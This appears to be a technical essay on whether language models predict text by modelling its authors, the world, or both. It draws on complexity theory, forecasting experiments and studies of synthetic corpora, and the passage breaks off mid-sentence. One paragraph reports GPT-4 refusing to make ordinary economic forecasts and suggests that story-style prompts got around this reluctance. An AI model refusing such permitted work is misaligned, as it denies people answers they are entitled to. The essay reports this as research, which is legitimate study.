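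Young's claim that the hierarchical version is the ideal for learning from a corpus also depends on an assumption about computability. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that a suitable mixture exists but not that a program can compute it. Freer and Roy prove that for an exchangeable sequence of real numbers, the distribution of the sequence is computable exactly when the distribution of θ is. A text can be coded as a number, so ordinary computable sources of text should pose no great difficulty. But Solomonoff's prior also includes sources whose probabilities may add up to less than 1 and can only be approximated from below by programs. Young assumes that the result extends to these sources and expects that this can be proved, but describes it as an open area. The definition of P_H and the bound do not depend on this assumption, but the claim that every exchangeable corpus requires such a mixture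 does. Young's paper is a single-author preprint.

None of this separates authors from the world. Young's own main worry about the method is that it is monolithic, because it compares whole machines by their outputs without recognising the parts they share. We have to add the division ourselves.

### The length of a divided description

Kolmogorov complexity provides a way of doing so. Write K(x) for the complexity of x. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines the conditional version, K(x | y), as the length of the shortest program that prints x when the computer also has y to hand. The chain rule states that describing two things together costs as much as describing one and then the other with its help:

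K(x, y) ≈ K(x) + K(y | x).

The two sides differ by an amount that grows at most like the logarithm of the lengths involved. Let W be a description of the world, P a description of the population of writers, A a list that gives the author of each document, and X the corpus. Applying the rule three times gives

K(W, P, A, X) ≈ K(W) + K(P | W) + K(A | P, W) + K(X | A, W).

The last term leaves out P because we assume that once we know who wrote a document, the rest of the population has no bearing on its wording.

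An encoding of the corpus has to specify W and P once, A whenever a new author has to be identified, and the wording of every document. Suppose the corpus has a trillion words in a billion documents. If identifying each document's author takes 10 bits, the authors take 10 billion bits in all, or a hundredth of a bit per word. If the wording takes 5 bits per word even when the author is known, it takes 5 trillion bits in all. Identifying authors then accounts for about a five-hundredth of the total, and wording accounts for nearly all of the rest.

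The formula gives the description length of the corpus together with an explanation of it. A shorter program may produce the corpus alone. By the chain rule, the difference is K(W, P, A | X), the number of bits needed to recover the explanation once the corpus is known. If the text doesn't determine who wrote it, a description that names the author uses bits on a fact that isn't needed to produce the text.

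### What it costs to name an author

Suppose a thousand authors are equally common, and knowing which of them wrote a document saves 0.05 bits per token. (A token is the unit that a language model predicts, usually a word or part of one.) Naming the author takes log2 1,000, or about 10 bits, so it shortens the total description only if the document is longer than about 200 tokens. Naming the author adds about 7.5 bits for a 50-token document and saves about 90 bits for a 2,000-token one.

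A mixture does better than this, because it doesn't have to name anybody. The number of bits by which naming author a costs more than averaging over all the authors is exactly

−log2 P(a | x),

where P(a | x) is the mixture's probability, after the text, that a wrote it. Say that 50 tokens have raised the true author's probability from 1/1,000 to 1/100. Naming the author would cost 10 bits on top of the author's own loss, but the mixture has paid only 3.3 bits, and 6.6 of the 10 would have been waste. If the thousand authors really are equally common, the mixture's expected loss is never worse than that of a predictor that ignores authorship, even on a text of five tokens.

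When documents share an author, a predictor needs to identify that author only once. Forty posts of 50 tokens each contain 2,000 tokens in total. If the predictor treats them all as the work of one person, it uses 10 bits to identify the author and saves 100 bits on the text. If it treats them as separate documents and identifies the author each time, it uses 400 bits to save the same 100. The author level in Austin and Panchenko's formula provides this saving, and much of it is lost when a corpus has its usernames removed and its posts shuffled.

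### Documents that depend on one another

Real documents are not exchangeable. The events a document can mention depend on its date, so a page from 2010 cannot mention a flood in 2020, but a page from 2021 can. A reply depends on the message it answers. A quotation reproduces another document's words exactly, which would be very unlikely if the two documents were drawn independently.

Shuffling a corpus makes its order uninformative, but doesn't make the documents independent given θ. A letter and its reply are still related wherever they land. De Finetti's theorem also assumes an infinite sequence, and finite collections can be exchangeable without being mixtures of independent draws. If two different pages are put in random order, each is equally likely to come first, but the second is certain to differ from the first. If the two positions were independent draws given some θ, they would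 match at least half the time. Developers who remove duplicates from a corpus create the same dependence on a large scale, because no document can repeat an earlier one.

Treating a whole thread as a single document, or making the year of writing part of the situation, sometimes restores the symmetry. Zhang and colleagues appeal to partial exchangeability, in which items can swap places within a group but not between groups. For example, the fruits in a shopping list can change order without affecting the sentence around them. The levels then have to follow the groups, so a corpus of conversations needs a level for the conversation, which belongs to no single author.

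Young cites a 2024 finding by Zhao and colleagues that language models did better when training kept each document separate from the others in the same batch of text than when it joined them into one sequence. This fits the view that the documents in a joined sequence are closer to independent draws than to one continuous text, though keeping irrelevant text out of the input might also help for other reasons.

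### Divisions that no text can tell apart

θ is unique, but its division into world and authors is not. Suppose that a town has one bridge, which is open or closed. In one account the bridge is closed and everybody reports it truthfully. In another it is open and everybody lies. Both give every document the same probability, so no quantity of text on the subject can favour one over the other. Only the prior weights can, and the account with the liars needs just a few more bits, enough to say "everyone writes the opposite". The chain rule is equally neutral. It works in any order, so one can describe the population first and then the world with its help, at nearly the same total length.

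Freer and Roy give a cleaner example with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Each ball drawn is put back along with another of the same colour, so the chance of drawing red, red, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. If a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the chance of tossing heads, heads, tails is also 1/12, and the two procedures agree on the probability of every other sequence as well. Freer and Roy write both as short programs. The coin program draws a hidden weight once and never changes it, while the urn program keeps only a running count of what it has drawn.

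A writer with a settled opinion resembles the coin, while a writer who has no opinion but tends to repeat whatever side they have already taken resembles the urn. Their essays can have the same probabilities sentence by sentence, so a predictor that counts the sides taken so far can match the opinionated writer perfectly with no variable for an opinion. Evidence that a network predicts as an author mixture would is therefore not evidence that it contains author variables.

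### Finding an author inside a simulated world

In a program that simulates the physical world, specifying an author takes as many bits as locating that person in space and time. A position in the observable universe, to the nearest metre, takes about 268 bits, and a moment since the Big Bang, to the nearest second, takes about 59. If knowing the author saves 0.05 bits per token, it takes about 6,500 tokens to offset these 327 bits, compared with 200 tokens to offset the 10 bits needed to pick a name from a list of a thousand.

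The program doesn't need the full address every time, though. Once it has located the Earth and the present half-century, specifying a place on the planet's surface and a second within those fifty years takes only about 80 bits. The other 247 or so bits are needed only once for the whole corpus. Choosing one person out of eight billion, instead of using coordinates, takes 33 bits.

A program could also omit authors' addresses, give only the address of the disk that stores the corpus, and read off the contents. Chance events in the simulation would then determine who wrote each page, so the bits needed to specify each author would add to the program's log loss instead of its length. The program would still simulate people who write, but it would have no author variable to read off.

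### Learning from a corpus or changing the computer

Young claims that training on a corpus amounts to changing the universal computer. Theorists have debated this claim informally. Some say the two operations hardly differ, since one can describe any universal computer to another as a string of bits, and the reverse ought to hold too. Others reply that neither operation reproduces the other perfectly, and that no change of computer can replace conditioning, which means updating on text already seen. One argument is that conditioning can rule machines out, whereas a universal computer can imitate every machine. It is not obvious, though, that reading the internet would rule any out.

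Given a finite corpus x, let V be a computer that runs the original computer U and checks whether the output begins with x. If it does, V deletes x and prints whatever follows. If not, V prints nothing. The probability that V prints a text beginning with y is M(xy), where M is U's universal prior, so V gives possible continuations the same relative probabilities as U does after x. V is also universal because, for any machine T, U has a program that prints x and then imitates T, and V imitates T when it runs that program. Conditioning on a finite text therefore eliminates many programs, but for every machine, some remaining program continues the text by imitating it.

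One flaw in the construction is that V prints nothing with probability 1 − M(x), which is almost 1 for a large corpus. This does not affect the odds between continuations, because prediction uses the ratio M(xy)/M(x), as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) sets out. For any given corpus, V's prior can be rescaled to come arbitrarily close to the full ratio while remaining the Solomonoff prior of some computer. But no program can work out the right scale from the corpus, since that would require computing M(x).

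The closest proven impossibility result concerns this step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives Sterkenburg's short proof that no program approximates these ratios from below. If one did, we could build a sequence by writing 0s until the program shows that the next 0 has a probability above 1/2, then writing a 1 and starting again. The program must eventually show this because the universal prior learns to expect more 0s. The sequence is computable, so the universal prior must come to predict it almost perfectly. But every 1 arrives when its probability is below 1/2, a contradiction. So a suitable computer exists for each corpus, but no general method converts corpora into such computers with the probabilities correctly scaled.

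One can avoid the ratio by treating the corpus as input to the computer instead of as text it has predicted. *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012) constructs a distribution of this kind that is approximable from below and, up to a constant factor, gives every outcome at least as much probability as any other distribution approximable from below. It is a different predictor from Solomonoff's prior conditioned on the same text.

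In the other direction, the replacement is only approximate. Fixing the first bits of U's program can make U behave exactly like any other universal computer, but conditioning on a corpus fixes only the first bits of U's output. However long the corpus, U still gives some weight to programs that print the same text and then continue it in ways that are unlikely under the other computer.

Young's claim is therefore correct for the next document. The updated weights are still positive on every universal computer, so by the equivalence theorem the updated mixture is again the Solomonoff prior of some computer. Young leaves the weights unscaled because of the same problem that affects V. But the new computer works for only one document. A predictor that kept using it would treat all later documents as independent draws and stop learning, so the computer has to change again with each new document.

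Solomonoff also recommends supplying prior knowledge by changing the computer so that useful concepts have short codes. Someone who does this by hand can favour any hypothesis as much as they like, but conditioning on a corpus x multiplies a hypothesis's weight by at most 1/M(x). A text with M(x) = 2^−1000 can therefore give a hypothesis at most a 1,000-bit advantage. If a trained model favours some pattern by more than this bound allows, the rest must come from somewhere else, such as the design of the network or the way developers trained it.

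## Arguments over whether predicting authors requires a model of the world

An author mixture could predict text without modeling the world if the world affected texts only through their writers' beliefs. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), takes roughly this position on language models. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that copying people's words does not amount to building a model of the world, because the people are the ones who have the model. In his opinion, a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

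Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued the opposite in a March 2023 interview with Patel. Patel suggested that predicting the next token might only ever match human performance. Sutskever replied that predicting it well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He included people's thoughts and feelings in that reality, so his claim covers author variables as well as world variables, but it does not specify how much of each a predictor needs.

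### Texts that are harder to predict than to write

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, made the case in more detail the next month. Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that training on human text does not limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it.

One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the two primes. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a predictor sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the rest. No known method can do that in a reasonable time on ordinary computers if the primes are large. With primes of 300 digits, a predictor that can't factor the product loses nearly 1,000 bits on the first prime, while one that can loses 1 bit, because it doesn't know which prime comes first. Both can then find the second prime by division.

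He makes the same point with hashes. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Computing the hash is easy, but if the function is good, the only practical way to recover the text is to try candidates. Anyone can choose a text, compute its hash, and write a line with the hash followed by the text, but predicting the text from the hash requires inverting the function.

Neither example requires a world beyond the author. The hypothesis "someone picks two primes, multiplies them and writes the product first" is short, and under it Bayes' rule puts all the weight on the two correct answers. The exact author mixture therefore predicts the list perfectly once it has the product. The difficulty is in computing the result of Bayes' rule, so the examples show that inferring what an author did can be harder than doing it.

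Yudkowsky's examples of news stories and the results sections of scientific papers are different, because their authors did not choose what to report. A chemist who writes up a drug trial believes the drug worked because it did. The text before the results section does not reveal this belief, so the best way to predict it is to predict how the trial went. Suppose one drug in ten of this type works, and this one did. A predictor that uses only this average loses 3.3 bits on the result. If a better model of the drug's chemistry leads it to assign success a probability of 90%, it loses 0.15 bits.

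Yudkowsky credits Sutskever with saying that learning to predict text is learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. For the results section of a chemistry paper, these processes include the chemical reactions as well as the chemist who reported them. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever similarly compared training text to "the whole world as projected by people onto text". But different processes can produce the same text, and in this comparison the world reaches the text through people's descriptions of it.

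### What limited resources allow

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, commented on Yudkowsky's post. He agreed that the difficulty of predicting text isn't limited to the human level, but objected that the same is true of being human, because part of what a brain does is predict its own sensory input, and the difficulty of that task has no limit either. He gave the example of a friend who worked on data from the Large Hadron Collider, whose brain needed a model of what huge numbers of particle collisions look like after passing through detectors and computers. Kulveit said that people and language models differ in the data they predict, their structures and the limits they face, but that both have to use limited computation where it reduces prediction error most.

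Yudkowsky imagines a person making up nonsense words, and a mind that has read all of that person's social media posts and gives the next word, "mongo", a probability of 20%. The mind's loss on that word is 2.3 bits, compared with 23.5 bits for guessing five letters at random, so its prediction reduces the total loss by about 21 bits, once. Kulveit thinks that such a prediction would take something far beyond superintelligence, and that a limited mind would devote little effort to such strings.

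Yudkowsky points out that a person just makes an error, whereas a predictor has to work out which error that person will make. Kulveit replies that random errors are unpredictable, like lottery numbers, and that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to copy the process that led to it. If a writer believes pi is 22/7 and writes it in binary, a predictor can reproduce every wrong digit by copying the belief and the conversion. This favours author variables, and in this example the predictor doesn't need the true value of pi.

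Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, compared text prediction to a game of rock paper scissors in which you see an encrypted copy of your opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted move still wins a third of the time, so we can infer very little about a player with an ordinary record from the difficulty of perfect play. Likewise, we can infer very little about a text predictor whose loss is far from the minimum from the difficulty of perfect prediction.

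Another commenter used chess as an objection. A model trained only on games between people would learn to predict human moves, and a chess engine, whose goal is to win, would crush it. The reply was that game records often state the result before the moves, so one could ask the model for a game that White wins and get superhuman play. Bayes' rule shows how far this goes:

P(move | White wins) = P(move) × P(White wins | move) / P(White wins).

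If White wins 40% of the games, the heading can multiply a move's probability by at most 2.5. A brilliant move that people play once in a thousand games would rise to at most once in 400, still far less often than an engine would play it. But the formula also shows why a predictor of human players benefits from understanding chess. It needs to estimate how often each move leads to a win, and the player's own opinion of the move can be a poor guide to that. Networks trained on game records do form representations of the board.

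### Whether a model thinks in order to predict people, or by predicting them

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that a language model is best seen as a predictor, but asked whether it does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say or by way of predicting it. The training objective does not settle this. In the first case, the model would work out what probably happened and use the answer to predict the writer. In the second, it would reproduce the steps a person would write down, and these would lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do when a person takes them.

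Christiano proposed asking a model to predict the outcome of a news story, and separately asking it to predict a person thinking step by step about what will happen next. If the imitated reasoning gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from predicting people. He expected each method to be better in some ways. Models have tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, but imitating human steps seemed to him the most useful for most economically relevant tasks. He thought a model that predicted perfectly would gain nothing from copying people's steps except a little extra computing time.

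The closest experiment so far favours direct prediction. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and summaries of recent news. All the questions were resolved after the models' training data ended. One prompt asked for a probability directly, and the other asked for a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the question on the day the answer became known. Lu scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

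OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135 when asked directly and 0.199 with the script (lower is better). GPT-4o did only slightly better when asked directly (0.188 against 0.194), and Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, did slightly better with the script (0.187 against 0.192). Lu's comparison differs from Christiano's test in two ways. The direct prompt also told the model to consider what might raise or lower the probability, so both versions involved some reasoning. The script prompt described the two forecasters as never wrong, which encourages a model to write confident characters instead of careful ones.

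*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared a bare request for a probability with 37 variations, using four models and 100 questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the Brier score by 0.011, and telling the model to be a superforecaster improved it by 0.001. After correction for the number of prompts, neither change was distinguishable from zero. A prompt that encouraged Bayesian reasoning clearly worsened the score, by 0.030. So prompting a model to reason in a recognisably human style does not reliably improve its forecasts.

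An earlier experiment pointed the other way. In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked GPT-4, whose training data then ended in September 2021, about events of 2022. When asked for stories in which characters learn who won the Oscars, it named the right Best Actor every time and the right Best Actress 42% of the time. Its answers to direct questions were often worse than random guesses. But GPT-4 refused to forecast inflation and unemployment when asked directly, and Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI had discouraged predictions in general, so the stories may have helped mainly by getting around that training.

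All three experiments used models that developers had trained further after the text-prediction stage, so the results reflect that training too. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) included base models, but only small ones, and asked them only for direct forecasts. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions ranged from 21% to 67%. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, scored highest, so these scores probably reflect little knowledge of the world. Christiano's question remains open for large base models. Sutton's claim that language models can't predict what will happen is harder to maintain, since o3's score of 0.135 is far better than chance, although the expert forecasters in Lu's study did better.

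### How an author's beliefs can make the world irrelevant

Sutton's position has a precise version. Let w be the state of the world, b the author's beliefs and x a document. To keep the formulas short, let b also include the author's aims and situation. If the world affects the text only through b, then

P(x | b, w) = P(x | b).

In statistical terms, the author's beliefs b screen off the state of the world w, so someone who knew exactly what the author believed would learn nothing more about the text from the facts. For a single document, a predictor can therefore use the author mixture, which has no term for the world. The world affects how common each belief is, but the mixture's prior weights already include that effect.

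For two documents by different authors, the probability is

P(x1, x2) = Σ P(w) × P(x1 | w) × P(x2 | w), summed over all w,

where P(x | w) is the average of P(x | b) over the beliefs that people tend to have when the world is in state w. The predictor can't observe either author's beliefs, and the two sets of beliefs are correlated because both depend on w. Treating the authors as independent draws from a population throws this correlation away.

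A predictor could capture the correlation between authors' beliefs without representing the world, by storing the joint probabilities of those beliefs. For 30 authors and one yes-or-no question, this table has over a billion entries. If the authors err independently, a predictor with a variable for the true answer can compute the whole table from 31 numbers, which are the probability that the answer is yes and each author's accuracy. So a predictor does not strictly need a world variable, but leaving it out requires far more storage.

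### Three witnesses

Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and three authors each independently answer it correctly with probability 0.9. All three write "yes".

A predictor that models each author separately gives each report a probability of 1/2, because without the shared fact it has no reason to expect "yes" from the second author after seeing it from the first. Its total loss is 3 bits. A predictor with a variable for the fact gives the three reports together a probability of

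1/2 × 0.9³ + 1/2 × 0.1³ = 0.365,

which is a loss of 1.45 bits. The saving comes entirely from the later reports:

| Report | Loss with separate authors (bits) | Loss with a shared fact (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First "yes" | 1 | 1 |
| Second "yes" | 1 | 0.286 |
| Third "yes" | 1 | 0.168 |
| Total | 3 | 1.454 |

The shared fact makes prediction worse when the three authors disagree, which happens 27% of the time. The predictor with the shared fact then loses 4.47 bits instead of 3. Averaged over all outcomes, it loses 2.27 bits. With many authors, the average saving approaches 0.53 bits per report.

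After three "yes" reports, the probability that the answer is yes is 0.729/0.730, or about 99.9%. If the next document is the log of an instrument that is right 99.9% of the time, the predictor gives the reading "yes" a probability of about 99.8%. Any one of the authors, knowing that they are right nine times in ten, would have given it about 90%. The predictor gives a fourth author only about a 90% probability of writing "yes", because that author may be mistaken. The same variable thus produces different predictions for a person and an instrument.

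None of the three authors is 99.9% sure, but a reader who had seen all three reports and weighed them correctly would be. This is a simple case of what Sutskever suggested to Patel, that a model could extrapolate from ordinary people to a person with far more insight than any of them. An author mixture could include this reader, but to predict what the reader would write, it would have to combine the reports itself. Some trained models can do a similar task, recovering a fact from clues scattered over many documents.

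### Shared mistakes

The example assumes that the authors' errors are independent. But all three might instead be repeating a rumour that is equally likely to be "yes" or "no" whatever the truth is, each reporting it correctly with probability 0.9. Three "yes" reports would again have probability 0.365, and every other combination would have the same probability as before. As with the bridge and the town of liars, both accounts fit the reports equally well, and more reports of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

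The instrument's reading distinguishes authors who followed the fact from authors who followed the rumour. It will be "yes" with probability 99.8% if they followed the fact and 50% if they followed the rumour. A "yes" roughly doubles the odds that they followed the fact, while a "no" multiplies the odds that they followed the rumour by about 200. After ten separate questions, each with three unanimous reports and a matching reading, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that authors like these follow the facts. So a predictor can learn how far to trust people on a subject, but only from texts whose content doesn't depend on those people's beliefs.

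Weather-station logs and the output of computer programs are nearly independent of what anyone believes. Some subjects have no such texts. Everybody agrees that vampires avoid garlic, and no measurement will ever contradict this, so a predictor predicts text just as well if it stores the claim in the same way as a fact about garlic.

The forecasts that Pham and Cunningham collected from GPT-4 may show the difference between fact and opinion. They asked the model to write a speech in which Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, goes through the past year's inflation figures month by month. On average, the figures in these speeches were closer to the expectations American consumers had reported in a University of Michigan survey than to actual inflation. When the speaker was an unnamed economics professor, the figures were rarely right. One would expect these results from a predictor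 that relies on what people believed and on who is speaking. But they come from one model from 2023, and consumers' expectations were also a reasonable basis for a forecast.

### How detailed the world has to be

A more moderate objection is that a predictor needs some model of the world, but a coarse one is enough, because each additional detail improves the predictions less than the one before. A predictor with limited resources would therefore represent the writer's immediate surroundings in some detail and everything else roughly.

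The first half of this seems right. Suppose that storing a fact takes 30 bits of a network's capacity and saves half a bit each time a text depends on it. The fact is then worth storing if it matters in more than 60 places in the corpus. That makes the capital of France well worth storing, but not the colour of a particular stranger's front door.

The second half is less convincing, because physical closeness to the writer matters only if it affects the text. Astronomers' catalogues give the brightness of galaxies billions of light years away to several decimal places, but they almost never describe the room where the astronomer worked. Surroundings also differ from writer to writer, so a predictor has to infer them from each document, while it needs to store facts that many writers share only once. One would therefore expect a predictor to hold detailed facts about whatever people often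 write about, and only a sketch of the writer's situation that it fills in as the text goes on.

Storing common beliefs once saves space even when people disagree. Suppose 1,000 authors have opinions on the same 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and each author differs from a common set of answers on 1% of them. Listing each author's opinions separately takes 10 million bits. Listing the common answers once, plus each author's exceptions, takes about 820,000. Fiction is similar, since even a fantasy novel changes only a few rules and keeps ordinary facts, such as that water is wet.

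But this saving is greatest for the most popular answers, whether or not they are true. Storing the truth as well is worthwhile because it helps predict how people will later correct their beliefs. Once an author's beliefs are known, facts about the world don't further help predict what the author writes at that moment. However, the author may learn something between one page and the next, and what they learn depends on the world.

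For example, a traveller writes in her diary on Monday that she will take the ten o'clock ferry the next day, but the harbour has cancelled it, and Tuesday's entry is about a wasted morning on the quay. A predictor could learn of the cancellation from notices in other documents, but not from Monday's entry. If travellers are right about ferries 95% of the time, a predictor that uses only her beliefs loses 4.3 bits when Tuesday's entry reports no ferry. One that gives the cancellation a probability of 99% loses about 0.01 bits. A predictor that tracked only travellers' general opinion would do no better than the one that uses only her beliefs, since they all expected the ferry too.

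If the diary belongs to a character in a novel, the novelist decides whether the ferry sails. The predictor still has to separate what the traveller believes from the facts that prove her wrong, but the novelist made up those facts, so the harbour's real notices don't help predict them.

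## Experiments on artificial corpora with known authors

Nobody knows the true mixture of authors behind web text, so nobody can measure how far a network trained on it falls short of the ideal predictor. Researchers who generate their own corpus know every author and every author's probabilities, so they can compute the ideal predictions exactly and compare a network's predictions with them.

### An encyclopaedia by three kinds of author

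In 2022 Andreas published a simple experiment of this kind. An imaginary encyclopaedia covers two sets of statements, A and B. Type-A authors believe the statements in A, type-B authors believe those in B, and type-O authors believe all of them, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author, who lists ten statements picked at random from the ones they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, with the three types equally common, and trained an LSTM on them without labelling the author's type. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads a text token by token and keeps a running summary of it, in this case 512 numbers long.

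Andreas then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the author's type from the network's summary after the fifth token. It was right for 98% of new articles. To see how good this is, suppose that A and B are the same size and don't overlap, that each statement is one token, and that authors pick statements independently. A list that mixes the two sets can only come from a type-O author. A list of five A statements is 32 times as likely from a type-A author as from a type-O author, so the best guess is type A. Guessing this way fails only when a type-O author happens to pick all five statements from the same set, which has probability 1/16. The best possible accuracy is therefore

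2/3 + 1/3 × 15/16 = 97.9%.

On these assumptions, the network's summary contained practically everything that five statements reveal about their author.

This inference greatly improves prediction. A predictor that ignores authorship loses 10 bits per article on which set each statement comes from. The author mixture gives ten A statements in a row a probability of just over 1/3, a loss of 1.6 bits. It loses 11.6 bits on a mixed article, but on average it still loses about 5 bits less per article than the predictor that ignores authorship. That is half a bit per token, ten times the saving assumed earlier for identifying a real author.

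When Andreas sampled articles from the network, 31% contained only A statements, 33% only B statements, and 36% a mixture. The true shares are almost exactly a third each, so the network may occasionally have switched to the wrong set partway through an article. Andreas also set the network's starting summary to its average value for type-A articles. The network then wrote as a type-A author 89% of the time and as a type-O author otherwise, so the information the probe found in the summary also influenced the output.

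As with Freer and Roy's coin and urn, neither test distinguishes an author variable from a record of the text. A network that only counted the statements and kept two flags, "A seen" and "B seen", would pass both. The corpus also has no underlying world that makes the statements in A true or those in B false, and no instrument reports on either, so the experiment does not test whether predicting authors requires world variables. Andreas points out that real authors write to achieve something and hold beliefs too complicated to list, and that language models of the time contradicted themselves within a document, which they would not have done if they had inferred authors this cleanly.

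### Documents with a hidden concept

A year earlier, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) used a similar mixture to explain in-context learning, the ability of language models to learn from examples in a prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability, although nobody had trained it to learn from examples.

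Xie and colleagues propose that each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines what tends to follow what. A network has to infer the concept to predict the document well, and it infers a concept from the examples in a prompt in the same way. They modelled a concept as a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and writes a token in each. The concept sets the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The generator draws one concept per document, as an author mixture draws one author.

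The proof depends on how fast wrong concepts lose weight. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one has changed by a factor of exp(n × r), where r is the average log probability that the wrong concept gives an example minus the average that the right one gives. If r settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially. The difficulty is that a prompt is an unlikely document, because a real biography doesn't jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name. Each jump may favour a wrong concept, but only up to a fixed amount, while every token inside an example tends to favour the right one. Suppose each token favours the right concept by half a bit on average and a jump can mislead by at most 2 bits. An example of ten tokens then multiplies the odds on the right concept by about 8, but examples of fewer than four tokens might never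 identify it.

Xie and colleagues tested this on an artificial corpus of 1,000 documents, about ten million tokens, generated from five concepts. The networks predicted better when the prompt had more examples and when the examples were longer, as the theory implies. When networks were trained on a single concept, extra examples made no difference. The networks also failed on prompts from five new concepts, so they had learned a mixture over just the concepts they had seen. But a corpus with only five concepts does little to favor learning anything broader.

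Two transformers (the type of network behind current language models), with 12 and 16 layers, had the same loss on new documents. They scored 81% and 85% on the prompts, a difference within the margin of error. An LSTM with a slightly higher loss scored 96%. Networks that predict ordinary documents about equally well can therefore differ a lot on unusual ones, which is consistent with Li and Teng's bound on approximate mixtures.

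### Memorising and generalising predictors

Two years later, Raventós and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the number of sources, which in their experiments were regression problems. Transformers trained on few problems could solve only those, but transformers trained on enough of them could solve new ones. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains results of this kind by comparing trained transformers with two ideal predictors.

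Their simplest setting uses urns, each containing balls of several colours in its own proportions. Before training, the researchers draw a fixed number of urns, with every possible set of proportions equally likely. For each training sequence, they pick one of these urns and draw balls from it, returning each ball before the next draw. One can think of an urn as an author and a ball as a word.

The memorising predictor is the mixture of the urns in the training set. The generalising predictor averages over all the urns that could have been in it. After t balls, it gives a colour that has come up c times the probability

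(c + 1) / (t + number of colours).

It needs only a running count, like Freer and Roy's urn program, and stores no particular urn.

Suppose there are two colours and the training set has two urns, one 90% red and one 20% red. After three red balls, the memorising predictor puts nearly all its weight on the 90% urn and gives red a probability of 89%. The generalising predictor gives it 80%. If the sequence comes from a training urn, the memorising predictor has the lower expected loss, because it uses the training urns' exact proportions. If the balls come from a new urn that is half red, then after 50 red balls in 100 the generalising predictor gives red a probability of 50%, while the memorising predictor puts nearly all its weight on the 20% urn and continues to lose an extra 0.32 bits per ball.

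The memorising predictor corresponds to a mixture over the authors in the corpus, and the generalising predictor to a mixture over everyone who might have written it. Neither mixture is the universal prior. If the balls alternate between red and black, the generalising predictor never does better than a coin toss, because all its hypotheses are urns. A network that matches the generalising predictor has a broader prior than the corpus requires, but that prior still covers only one family of sources.

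Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on the urns and on two other tasks, linear regression and classification. With few sources, the networks ended up close to the memorising predictor, and with many they stayed close to the generalising one. In between, they began near the generalising predictor and moved to the memorising one as training went on. This needs explaining, since the memorising predictor nearly always has the lower loss on the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues propose that training behaves like Bayesian inference over the two strategies, with

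log odds of memorising = γ × N^(1−α) × (loss advantage) − (complexity penalty).

Here N is the number of training steps, and the loss advantage is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training sequences. The complexity penalty is high when there are many sources, because the memorising predictor has to store them all. Early in training the penalty outweighs the evidence for memorising, so the network generalises. That evidence grows with N, though less than proportionally, until it outweighs the penalty.

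The penalty comes from a prior that gives a strategy weight 2^(−K^β), where K is the length of the shortest program for it and β is a constant. Solomonoff's mixture uses the same weighting with β = 1, but applies it to sources rather than to strategies for inferring them. On this view, program length helps determine which author mixture the network learns. Since K is uncomputable, Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compressing each predictor's code and data with several standard compressors and taking the smallest result.

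They fitted three constants (α, β and γ) to part of their results and predicted the rest. For regression, the predictions accounted for 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs. For classification, average agreement was 0.92, and for the urns the rank correlation was 0.97. Their formula also implies that the time before a network switches to memorising grows more than proportionally with the number of sources, and the experiments confirmed this. If α were 1/2, doubling the ratio of the penalty to the loss advantage would quadruple the time.

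The evidence for program length as such is weaker than these figures suggest, because fitting β can compensate for errors in the estimate of complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues assume a simple relation between a program's complexity and its difficulty for a transformer, which they call a crucial limitation. Their fit also covers only sequences from the training sources. Results from small networks may not carry over to large ones. In their experiments, wider networks memorised more, and the fitted β fell as width increased, so a very large language model may face a smaller complexity penalty for storing many individual sources.

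### How many sources it takes

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the switch from the data alone, without fitted constants or estimates of program length. They use the same urns as sources and call them topics. A topic is a set of probabilities for the K words of the vocabulary, and each of the N documents in a corpus has T tokens drawn from one of D topics. They call the predictor specialised and find the term "memorising" misleading, since the predictor stores the D topics and not the N documents.

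The derivation rests on a standard result in statistics, that estimating p unknown numbers from n tokens costs about p/(2n) in excess loss per token. (Their formulas use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, or 1.44 bits.) The specialised predictor has to learn K − 1 probabilities for each of D topics, so from a corpus of NT tokens its excess loss is about

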